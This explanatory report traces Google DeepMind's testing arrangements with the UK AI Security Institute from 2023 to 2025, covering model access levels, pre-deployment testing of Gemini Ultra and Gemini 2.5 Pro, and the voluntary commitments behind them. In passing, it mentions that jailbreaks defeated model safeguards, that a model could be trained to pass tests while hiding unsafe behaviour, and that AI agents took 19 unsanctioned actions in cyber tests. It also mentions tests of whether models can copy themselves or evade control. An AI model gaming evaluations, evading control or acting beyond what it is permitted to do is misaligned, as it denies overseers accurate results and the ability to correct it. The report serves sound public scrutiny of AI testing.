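# Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute: Model Access, Testing and Research Partnership since 2023

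## The company, the institute and what testing before release involves

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of the American company Google and develops the Gemini models. The AI Security Institute is a UK government body that tests advanced AI models for severe risks, such as help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The two have worked together voluntarily since 2023, when the company promised early access to its models. In December 2025, the company signed a research agreement with the UK government. Most of the terms of the testing are unpublished.

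### Google DeepMind and Gemini

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google, which is based in California, bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Its headquarters are still in London, which is unusual for a leading AI developer. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside UK jurisdiction.

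Gemini is a family of general-purpose models that Google launched in December 2023. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google helped to fund, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro as an example of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that is among the most capable available. Gemini models are "closed", which means that Google keeps the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, on its own computers. Everyone else uses the models through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive its answers.

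Two kinds of company document matter for the history of the testing. A model card describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, is Google DeepMind's policy for finding and handling severe risks from its models.

### The institute

The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states its mission as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The department argued that a state tester was needed because companies did most of the testing of their own leading systems, and nobody outside could verify the results. It added that only governments could run tests related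 to national security, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge.

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note at the head of its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the institute would also start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. What the institute tests has changed less than its name. The 2023 plan covered misuse, harms to society, the strength of safeguards and loss of human control. The institute's website now lists cyber misuse, safeguards, autonomy and human influence among its research areas, along with work on making AI systems behave as intended. The website's examples do not include bias and discrimination, which were in the founding plan.

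Four questions recur in its testing of models:

- whether a model can help someone to cause harm with chemical or biological agents
- whether it can carry out or assist a cyberattack
- whether it can act for long stretches without human direction, for instance by copying itself or evading control
- whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them.

The methods vary in cost and in how much labour they take. Automated tests put large sets of questions to a model and grade the replies. In "capture the flag" exercises, the model has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text, which makes success easy to score. Specialists also attack a model by hand, which is known as red teaming. The most expensive method compares people who do a task with the model's help to people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

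The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million in funding each financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its director, Henry de Zoete, is a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. Several of its senior people come from the companies whose models it tests. Pawan Mudigonda, one of its research directors, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. By April 2026 the institute had tested over 30 models, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of trends across two years of this work.

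The institute began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 22 July 2026 the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that it would take responsibility for the institute and that other departments would take over DSIT's functions. It gave no date. Since the announcement, the Cabinet Office has acted as the institute's parent department. It announced a change of leadership in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and in October it issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) with the institute and two other bodies.

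In November 2026, however, the institute's website still placed it within DSIT. The page had been updated since the July announcement, because it listed Leung as vice-chair, an appointment made public on 23 September. Most likely, the Cabinet Office has taken charge in practice but the formal transfer is unfinished, or perhaps only the website is out of date. This matters because DSIT signed the December 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind.

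### What the institute has no power to do

The institute is not a regulator. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the institute's tests would not aim to designate any system "safe", and that the institute would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The institute has said that it can't certify systems as safe because testing methods are too new. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it is much harder to show that a model is unable to, because a better prompt, an added tool or some extra training may bring out an ability that the testers missed.

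Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same view in November 2026, warning that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. The committee counted ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of a legal right to obtain models and of a power to restrict or halt their release.

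Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* includes an exchange in the House of Lords in June 2026 that illustrates how testing before release works in practice. A peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both before launch. The decision to release was Anthropic's alone, though it may have dealt with some of the weaknesses, and whether they were serious enough to justify a delay is a separate question.

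Governments have wavered on changing this. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that ministers promised to put the institute on a statutory footing before it was renamed. The promise was to strengthen its voluntary role with developers, which falls short of a right to demand models. When asked directly about statutory powers in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

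In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator able to compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Later that month the AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across 122 runs of its own cyber tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, afterwards defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law. In October Narayan appealed to developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but no UK law lets the institute enforce this.

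### What "access" can mean

When a company says it gave a tester access to a model, it may mean any of several kinds of access, and each lets the tester find out different things.

*Example: testing for help with a nerve agent*

A tester wants to know whether a model could help an amateur to make a nerve agent.

A tester using a chat window types the request into the public product, and the model refuses. This shows that the product refused that wording on that day, but the model might still know the answer. Usage limits may also prevent the tester from collecting enough replies for sound statistics.

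When testers have access to an API with the safety filters on, their software sends the same request in thousands of wordings and counts how many succeed. This measures the protection an ordinary business customer would encounter. Much of that protection may come from the filters, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

The tester repeats the exercise through an API with the filters off. If the model still refuses, its training provides part of the protection. If it answers, only the filters were blocking the answer, so anyone who bypasses them will get it too.

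Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. A "helpful-only" version has not had this training, so it attempts the task, and chemists can judge whether its instructions would work. A poor answer from this version suggests a lack of knowledge rather than a disguised refusal.

A tester with access to a model's weights can retrain it on specialist chemistry and examine its internal activity as it answers. This can expose knowledge that prompting did not bring out.

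Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort these arrangements into three classes. "Black-box" access lets the tester send requests and read the output, "grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access adds all of them. By this classification, access to a helpful-only model with its filters off is still black-box if the tester sees only the output. The terms "black-box access" and "API access" in a company's document therefore leave out most of what a reader would want to know. Black-box testers may or may not see the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, which can help to distinguish a refusal from a real inability.

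One grey-box method shows why deeper access gives more reliable results. A model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. If it gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has only about a 1% chance of seeing that answer. A tester who can see the probabilities can estimate the rate directly, even if the answer never appears.

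There is little dispute that deeper access to a model improves testing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that testers with access to a model's inner workings can mount stronger attacks and interpret the model more thoroughly, and that documents about how a company trained and tested the model help outsiders aim their tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the value of deeper access as settled among academics, but notes a gap between the secure arrangements that are possible and those in use.

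Companies have reasons to limit testers' access, since weights are among their most valuable secrets and a leaked method for defeating safeguards would help real attackers. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk from outside testing, including theft of the model and stolen login details. Testers can avoid some of these risks by doing white-box work on the company's premises, or through an interface that leaves the weights on the company's servers. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to the stakes, so that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while white-box access suits a model with a step change in ability or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

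*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers grant more access, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely made public.

The institute has sometimes had much more access than that. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave it both test models without guardrails and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards between May and August 2025. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the testing found over a dozen weaknesses, which led to fixes. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. These cases show what a company can share with the institute when it chooses to, which makes them a useful comparison for Google DeepMind's arrangements.

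### Why the date of a test matters

Pre-deployment access means an outside tester receives a model before the public does, while the company can still retrain it, strengthen its filters, leave out a feature, or delay the launch. Anthropic says it gave the UK institute and its American counterpart several early versions of its filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The testers found weaknesses, and Anthropic's engineers used the findings to improve the filters.

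A test after release can only inform later fixes. These may still be worth having for a closed model such as Gemini, because it runs on the company's computers and a fix there reaches every user. Some fixes are quick. OpenAI says it took one business day to fix faults that the American institute had found in ChatGPT Agent and that let an attack succeed about half the time. But the public, including anyone who wants to misuse the model, has access to it in the meantime. If the test reveals a dangerous ability in the model itself, the company has to consider withdrawing or restricting a product that people already depend on, which is a much harder decision than postponing a launch.

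The time available also limits what testers can do. The AI Security Institute has described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A standard round with some manual work takes one to two weeks, and a full round with expert attacks and human studies can take several weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Yet Charnock and colleagues note that the institute and another tester, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough time for little more than automated tests.

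The tester usually receives a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development, and the company may keep changing the model until launch. The earlier the tester receives the checkpoint, the greater the chance that the public gets a different version. To interpret a statement that the institute tested a model "before release", readers therefore need to know which version it received and how long before launch.

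## 2023: the promise of early access and the dispute over its meaning

Google DeepMind first promised the UK government access to its models in spring 2023, before the institute existed and before Google had launched Gemini. The public wording did not specify a model or date. Officials and the companies then spent months working out what the promise meant. The main public source for what they settled on is a January 2025 magazine article.

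### The Downing Street meeting and the June announcement

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met chief executives Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak turned the conversation from economic opportunities to risks. All three executives agreed to give the government access to their latest models before release, so that a new taskforce of officials could test them for dangers.

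The joint statement from that day is vaguer. In the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the chief executives agreed to "work closely" with the Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. The statement does not mention access to models.

On 12 June, Sunak announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The access would help build better evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and improve the government's understanding of the opportunities and risks. TIME reported that the government had negotiated this wording with the companies but not agreed the technical details.

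The wording left four things open:

- Which models the companies would share. It could mean every new model, only the most capable ones, or a few that each company chose.
- When they would share them. "Early" suggests before the public has the model. "Priority" may only mean ahead of other outside researchers, which could be after launch.
- What form the access would take. The government might receive the weights, or it might only send text to a model on the company's computers.
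- What would follow from a test. Sunak did not say what a company would do if testers found a danger, or what the government would do if a company withheld a model.

A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. It also warned that, without a legal framework, companies working this closely with government could influence the approach to the safety of their own technology.

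By September, officials were describing the promise more ambitiously. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote that the Prime Minister had announced the companies' commitment to "deep model access". But in June Sunak had said "early or priority" access, which concerns when testers get a model, not how much of it they can examine. The taskforce was also arranging computing power for fine-tuning (giving a model extra training) and interpretability research (studying a model's inner workings). For a closed model, both need the weights or a special interface from the developer, so the taskforce seems to have expected more than the June wording secured.

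### The request for model weights

In the negotiations, the government asked for full access to the weights, which would have allowed white-box testing. TIME reported that the Downing Street team had also wondered whether the companies would transfer models to secure government computers. Testers could then have asked about classified subjects such as nuclear secrets without the companies being able to watch.

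The companies refused. Giving the weights to one government would have made it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. The companies had also spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and a copy on government computers would have been one more target.

The Financial Times reported on the talks in late September. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023), a summary of that report, noted that the companies had no legal duty to share this information. According to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*, Anthropic said that handing over weights would have "significant security implications" and that it was looking at API access instead. A person close to the government's discussions told the Financial Times that the companies were not being obstructive and had reasonable concerns.

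These accounts contain little about Google DeepMind in particular. The best evidence of its position is a letter it published on 27 October 2023, after the Technology Secretary asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) states that the company expected more attempts to steal models as they became more powerful, and was strengthening its defences against the theft of weights. It lists "structured model access for selected researchers" among the company's areas of work with the taskforce. Structured access usually means controlled use of a model while the developer keeps the weights, so the phrase is consistent with access through an API.

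Google DeepMind added that it was already giving structured access to "one of our leading models" for outside testing. It did not name the model or the testers, say whether the model was already public, or promise the same access to later models.

Officials eventually dropped the request for weights. According to TIME, they had concluded that a chat interface was enough for the tests they wanted to run, and they privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. They also wanted to keep the companies cooperative rather than risk losing access altogether. TIME gave no date for the decision, but the Financial Times report suggests the matter was still open almost four months after Sunak's announcement.

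The technical reason is only partly convincing, because researchers cannot study a model's inner workings through a chat interface. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that some of the experiments needed for greater confidence in a model's safety could only take place at the companies, "at least with the current level of access". But the institute still lacked the infrastructure and expertise to examine weights in January 2025, so it could have done little with them in 2023. Irving said the institute would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

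### Terms for testing on the companies' computers

Without the weights, the government's testers had to send their questions to computers that the companies controlled, and company employees might be able to watch the tests. TIME reported that some researchers worried a company could use what it saw to change a model so that it hid unsafe behaviour and passed. For example, a company could train its model to refuse the exact test questions. The model might still answer similar questions from the public, and the testers would overestimate its safeguards.

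The two sides compromised. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the institute's tests, so their staff would have no stored questions to study or use in training. They also agreed that individual testers need not identify themselves. This made it harder for the companies to guess the subject of a test, since knowing that a tester was a virologist, for example, would give them a good idea of it.

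In return, the testers agreed not to enter classified information, because anything they typed would go to computers outside government. They would ask about harmless substitutes instead.

Irving spoke on the record about the substitutes, but the other terms rest on TIME's reporting, and neither side has published them. TIME did not describe any way for the institute to check that a company kept no logs, so this protection may depend on trust. It also disadvantages the companies, since developers often use logs to detect misuse and investigate faults. Without logs, a company relies on the institute to explain what it found.

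The rule on classified information weakens the government's argument that national security tests need to be run by the state. It lets specialists use classified knowledge to plan a test and judge the answers, but not include it in a question.

*Example: testing with a harmless virus*

To find out whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus, a tester chooses a harmless virus that requires similar laboratory skills.

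The tester asks the model to design an experiment with the harmless virus and to explain why a step might have failed. Biologists then judge whether the advice is correct and detailed enough to be useful.

If the advice is good, the model probably has general skills that would also help with the dangerous virus. Irving defended the method this way to TIME, saying that a model capable of advanced experimental design for one can do the same for the other. If the advice is poor, the model probably lacks those skills, although a better prompt might bring them out.

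The result is less informative about knowledge that applies only to the dangerous virus. The model may have learned a crucial detail about that virus from a scientific paper, which questions about the harmless virus would not reveal. The test can also overstate what the model knows. If the developer removed material on dangerous viruses from the training data, the model could do well on questions about the harmless virus and badly on the dangerous one.

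The exercise also does not test the model's safeguards. A model should answer a question about a harmless virus, so a helpful answer does not show whether it would refuse to help with a dangerous one. To find out, the tester must also make openly harmful requests, which can be done without classified information.

According to TIME, the institute later used tests of this kind on three models before their release, including Google's Gemini Ultra.

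### What the companies agreed at Bletchley Park

On 2 November 2023, the second and final day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ten countries and the European Union held a session on testing with ten companies, including Google and Google DeepMind, which were listed separately. The UK government published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the session's chair.

The participants "recognised the importance" of testing the next generation of models together. They acknowledged that new models need rigorous risk assessment before and after deployment, and that developers have a responsibility to test them for safety. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations take place. They planned to invest in their own testing, share results with other countries where safe, and work towards common standards.

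No company promises in the statement to give a government a model, and most of the specific plans are for governments. The institute's first milestone was to have its evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due for deployment in 2024. This deadline applied to the institute, not the companies.

The division of work between governments was also unclear in Google DeepMind's case. Each government was to ensure outside evaluations of models "developed within their countries". Because Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned, the UK and the United States could each claim that role for Gemini. Under the statement, governments also kept their responsibilities for models used in their countries, which gave the UK a second basis for involvement but left open who should test first.

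Sunak gave a bolder account in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), where he announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that the UK had to their models.

In the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Hassabis welcomed the institute and called for a collective effort to develop robust safety tests, but did not mention access to Google DeepMind's models. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. The session statement suggests it was voluntary, because it contains no penalties and no duty to submit a model. Labour, then in opposition, said the same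 day that it would require companies to submit new models for independent tests before release.

### Whether the companies made a firm promise

The meaning of these statements came into dispute in 2024, when Politico reported that several companies had not given the institute access before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that only Google DeepMind had shared its models before deployment, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to do so. It concluded that AI companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* also treated early access as a commitment, writing that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had agreed to provide their latest models before release.

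This reading is open to dispute because none of the official texts from 2023 contains such a broad promise. The June wording refers to "models" without specifying all models, and it allows "priority" access instead of "early" access. The session statement from Bletchley contains no promise of access. The firmest language in November came from Sunak, who had an obvious interest in presenting the summit as a success.

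Google DeepMind's later account of the summit is consistent with this. *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024) lists the Bletchley Declaration, the new safety institutes and an international scientific report among the summit's concrete results, but no agreement on testing. The omission is weak evidence, since a short list in a company blog post can easily leave something out.

The companies did promise something, however. In June, Sunak used the word "committed" about wording that the companies had helped to negotiate, and TIME's account of the May meeting refers to access before release. Anthropic's reply to Politico also stopped short of a denial. Its co-founder Jack Clark called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", as the Center for AI Safety reported. Meta was not one of the three companies in the June announcement, and its spokesperson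 argued that an American company should only have to comply with American rules.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic probably agreed in conversation to give early access and had not settled the details when Sunak announced it. There is no good evidence that they promised to submit every model, allow a minimum testing period or delay a launch until the institute had finished. A company that shared one model before release and the next one after could therefore argue that it had kept to the June wording, although Sunak's speech at Bletchley gave the public reason to expect more. Google and other developers signed written safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

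## 2024: Gemini Ultra and the first tests before release

Gemini Ultra was probably the first model that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) tested before release. The test was under way by early February 2024, according to unnamed sources cited by journalists. The institute's progress reports and first-year review do not name any Gemini version. There is no confirmed case of the institute testing Gemini 1.5 or Gemini 2.0 before release.

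### The test of Gemini Ultra

Google announced the first Gemini models on 6 December 2023. It launched the mid-sized model, Pro, that day and held back the largest, Ultra, for more safety checks. Ultra reached the public on 8 February 2024 in a paid version of the Gemini chat product. If the institute received Ultra after the announcement, it had at most nine weeks to test it before release.

In the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) wrote on 5 February that the institute had started pre-deployment testing on models from "leading AI companies", which he did not name. Two days later the Financial Times reported that the institute had access to unreleased models such as Gemini Ultra, according to The Verge's summary, *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* also lists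 Gemini Ultra as an unreleased model under test, but it covers the same dispute over the speed of testing and probably draws on the same Financial Times story.

In January 2025, TIME reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the institute had tested Gemini Ultra before its public launch. Two of them said the test had found no significant risks that were previously unknown.

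There is good evidence that the test took place. TIME described it as previously unreported, so its journalist had probably missed the Financial Times story and relied on separate sources. The test would also fit AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which repeats a March Budget announcement that the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment. Gemini Ultra had come out a month before the Budget. The other obvious candidate was Anthropic's Claude 3, released two days before the Budget, but the Center for AI Safety wrote that Anthropic had left the institute no time to test it.

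The evidence for the result is weaker because it comes from two unnamed people, and TIME did not say whether they worked for the institute, Google or someone else. Both organisations had reason to want the test to look uneventful. The test reportedly found no *unknown* risks, but it could still have confirmed serious known ones, such as safeguards that Google already knew were weak.

It is also unclear how closely the institute could examine the model. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a blog post from May 2024, reports that Google gave outside testers Gemini Ultra with its safety training and filters in place, and that they could not train it further. AI Lab Watch infers that the institute was "apparently" among these testers. If so, the institute would have had trouble telling whether the model refused a request because it lacked the knowledge or only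 because a filter worked. But it had negotiated its own terms with the companies, including the one on logging, and may have received a different version.

TIME did not report when the test began, which checkpoint the institute received or whether Google changed anything afterwards. The institute often keeps its results private, citing security and intellectual property.

### The institute's method in early 2024

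AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) came out on 9 February, the day after Gemini Ultra's release, and is the best guide to how the institute probably tested it. The institute kept to the risk areas of its 2023 plan and described four techniques. Its early studies give an idea of what each could reveal:

- In automated tests, the accuracy of language models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.
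- Red teaming builds on the automated results, which show experts where to probe. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that users could get past a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts. More sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours.
- On human uplift, the extra help a model gives beyond web search, early research found that the two often provided similar information. Models sometimes gave better coaching when a user was stuck, but they were also frequently wrong.
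- Agent tests give a model tools and a goal. In a demonstration with METR, a research group, an AI agent had to steal a student's login details. It researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an email account to send it from.

Some of this early work was not rigorous. In a study of cyberattacks conducted with the security firm Trail of Bits, experts judged how much a model would help a novice. The study had no comparison group of people working without a model, so it could not measure that help directly.

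The institute had about two dozen researchers and could not test every model. It chose models by estimating how likely they were to have harmful abilities, based on the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be. Gemini Ultra was an obvious choice because it was Google's largest model and was due to go into a consumer product.

The institute gave developers feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the results. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders cannot judge how thorough the Gemini Ultra test was, which makes the reported result hard to interpret.

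### The companies' complaints

The Financial Times story of February 2024 mainly concerned friction over the tests. According to The Verge's summary, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute for clarity. Gale (2024) reported in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. They also wanted the institute to work faster. People close to the companies told the Financial Times that developers had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of a test.

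Hogarth replied on LinkedIn that the companies had agreed that governments should test their models before release, and that the institute was putting this into practice. His account of the Bletchley summit was firmer than its published statement supports. A government spokesperson said that the institute would share its findings "as appropriate" and would expect companies to "take any relevant action ahead of launching" where it found risks.

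This answered only part of the companies' question. The government expected them to act on a bad result, but the spokesperson did not explain how serious a risk had to be or who would decide whether a fix was good enough. Gale's account of the replies does not include a time limit for testing either, and an open-ended test is a problem for a company with a launch date. But the institute was three months old and using new methods, so it may not have been able to estimate reliably how long testing would take.

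The Ada Lovelace Institute made the opposite objection in May 2024, arguing that testing was "meaningless" without the power to block a dangerous model. It compared the arrangement to a drug trial in which the regulator could not refuse approval. Testing can still help without that power, because a developer that learns of a weakness before launch may choose to fix it. But the Ada Lovelace Institute was right that nothing obliged a developer to do so. The Gemini Ultra test probably did not settle how useful such testing is, because if it found nothing new, as TIME's sources said, Google had no new finding to act on.

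### What Politico reported about Google DeepMind

On 17 April 2024, Greg Clark, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether the institute had had access to new models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan replied that the institute was testing models both before and after deployment. She would not name them, saying this was "highly commercially sensitive information" (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024).

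Politico published its article on the testing agreement two days later. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) cites the article as reporting that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, by giving access to its Gemini model. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to provide any unreleased models. The Center for AI Safety's summary agrees, and adds that people at the other laboratories worried about intellectual property leaks and about tests delaying their releases.

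Neither summary identifies the Gemini version, though the timing points to Ultra. Neither describes the depth of the access or suggests that Google DeepMind had promised to share later models. The article is therefore evidence that by April 2024 Google DeepMind had shared at least one model early and three competitors had not, but not that the company routinely gave the institute its models.

Google DeepMind may have been more willing than its competitors to work with the British government, perhaps because its headquarters are in London. It may also have helped that Google announced Gemini Ultra two months before releasing it, which left time for outside testing without delaying the release. A company that announces a model on the day it goes on sale has to share it with testers in secret, with a greater risk that a leak will spoil the launch.

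The committee was concerned that the institute might not be getting the access it needed. In its May 2024 report, it asked the government to confirm:

- which models the institute had tested before deployment, how it had tested them and what it had found
- whether developers had made changes as a result, or had refused to
- which models the institute had been unable to obtain, and why.

The committee also wanted the government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish its reasons. Answers to these requests would have settled most of the uncertainty about Gemini Ultra. The government's reply, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025), appeared on 10 January 2025, after a general election and a change of government. Six days later, TIME presented the Gemini Ultra test as news. This is only weak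 evidence that ministers had not disclosed the test, because TIME had also overlooked the Financial Times report.

### The May 2024 results

The institute published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. These results came from tests it ran in April on models already available to the public, so they were not from the Gemini Ultra test.

The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. AISI (2024) measured whether models complied with harmful requests, answered questions correctly and completed tasks such as coding challenges. Another language model graded some of the replies, and the institute checked a sample of these grades against human ones. It found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past safeguards, worked on the models. Some models could also provide knowledge with both beneficial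 and harmful uses.

The institute declined to name the models or the companies, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The parliamentary committee counted five models, while AISI later referred to four "from major companies". A Gemini model may well have been among them. Because the models were not named, customers could not tell whose safeguards had failed, and Google faced no public pressure to improve its own.

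In the progress report that accompanied the results, the institute said it had seen "real engagement" from leading companies on testing before deployment, and promised to share more later. A month earlier, Politico had reported that most of them had not provided early access. Both accounts could be true, since a company can negotiate seriously for months without handing over a model. The only completed early test in the progress report is the one from the Budget.

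### Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.0

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024, a week after Gemini Ultra's release, and at first offered it only to a limited group of developers and business customers. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5, outside testers had black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint for several weeks, through a chat interface and an API. They could turn the safety filters down or off, which gave them a better view of the model itself than testers of Gemini Ultra apparently had. They chose their own methods. Some worked full time, and others worked one to three days a week.

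The technical report describes the testers as academic, civil-society and commercial organisations and does not mention a government body. AI Lab Watch nevertheless inferred that the institute had "apparently" received Gemini 1.5 Pro before deployment. This is an outside observer's guess, and the description of the testers counts against it but does not rule out a separate arrangement. Google paid the groups it described but would be unlikely to pay a government tester, and it might have kept any work with the institute confidential.

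AISI expanded its early testing during the year and by the autumn was referring to "several pre-deployment tests". In November, Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that had worked with the institute to test their most advanced models. This is the clearest official confirmation from 2024 that Google DeepMind took part. Ilott and Leung counted 16 models in all but did not list them or say which ones Google DeepMind had shared before release.

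By then OpenAI had stated in its launch documents that the institute had tested o1 before release, and Anthropic had stated the same about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The British and American institutes had also published some of their findings on a version of Claude, including that testers could "routinely" get round its safeguards. For Gemini Ultra, the only comparable information is the one-sentence result that two unnamed people gave TIME. Google DeepMind was probably the first of the three companies to share a model before release, but by the end of 2024 the public knew less about the testing of its models than about the testing of its competitors' models.

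Google introduced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, too late for the institute's first-year review to cover its launch. In January 2025, TIME wrote that the institute had tested "at least three" frontier models before their public launches, and named Gemini Ultra, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute may have tested others, but there is no good public evidence that Gemini 1.5 or Gemini 2.0 was among them.

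## March to August 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches the institute after release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and, by its own account, gave it to the AI Security Institute only afterwards. It disclosed this five months later, when 60 parliamentarians accused it of breaking safety commitments it had signed in Seoul in May 2024. Google replied that it was meeting them. Much of the dispute depends on when a model counts as "deployed", which the commitments do not define.

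### What Google signed in Seoul

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit six months after the meeting at Bletchley Park. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May, although some press reports date the summit to February 2024.

Sixteen organisations signed at first, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The commitments are voluntary. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, and three of its eight paragraphs matter for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

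- Paragraph I: companies will assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, "including before deploying that model or system". They should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example from independent testers or their home governments.
- Paragraph VII: companies will be open with the public about how they carry out the first six paragraphs. They may hold back information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, but should still share it with trusted bodies as appropriate.
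- Paragraph VIII: companies will explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" are involved in assessing the risks of their models.

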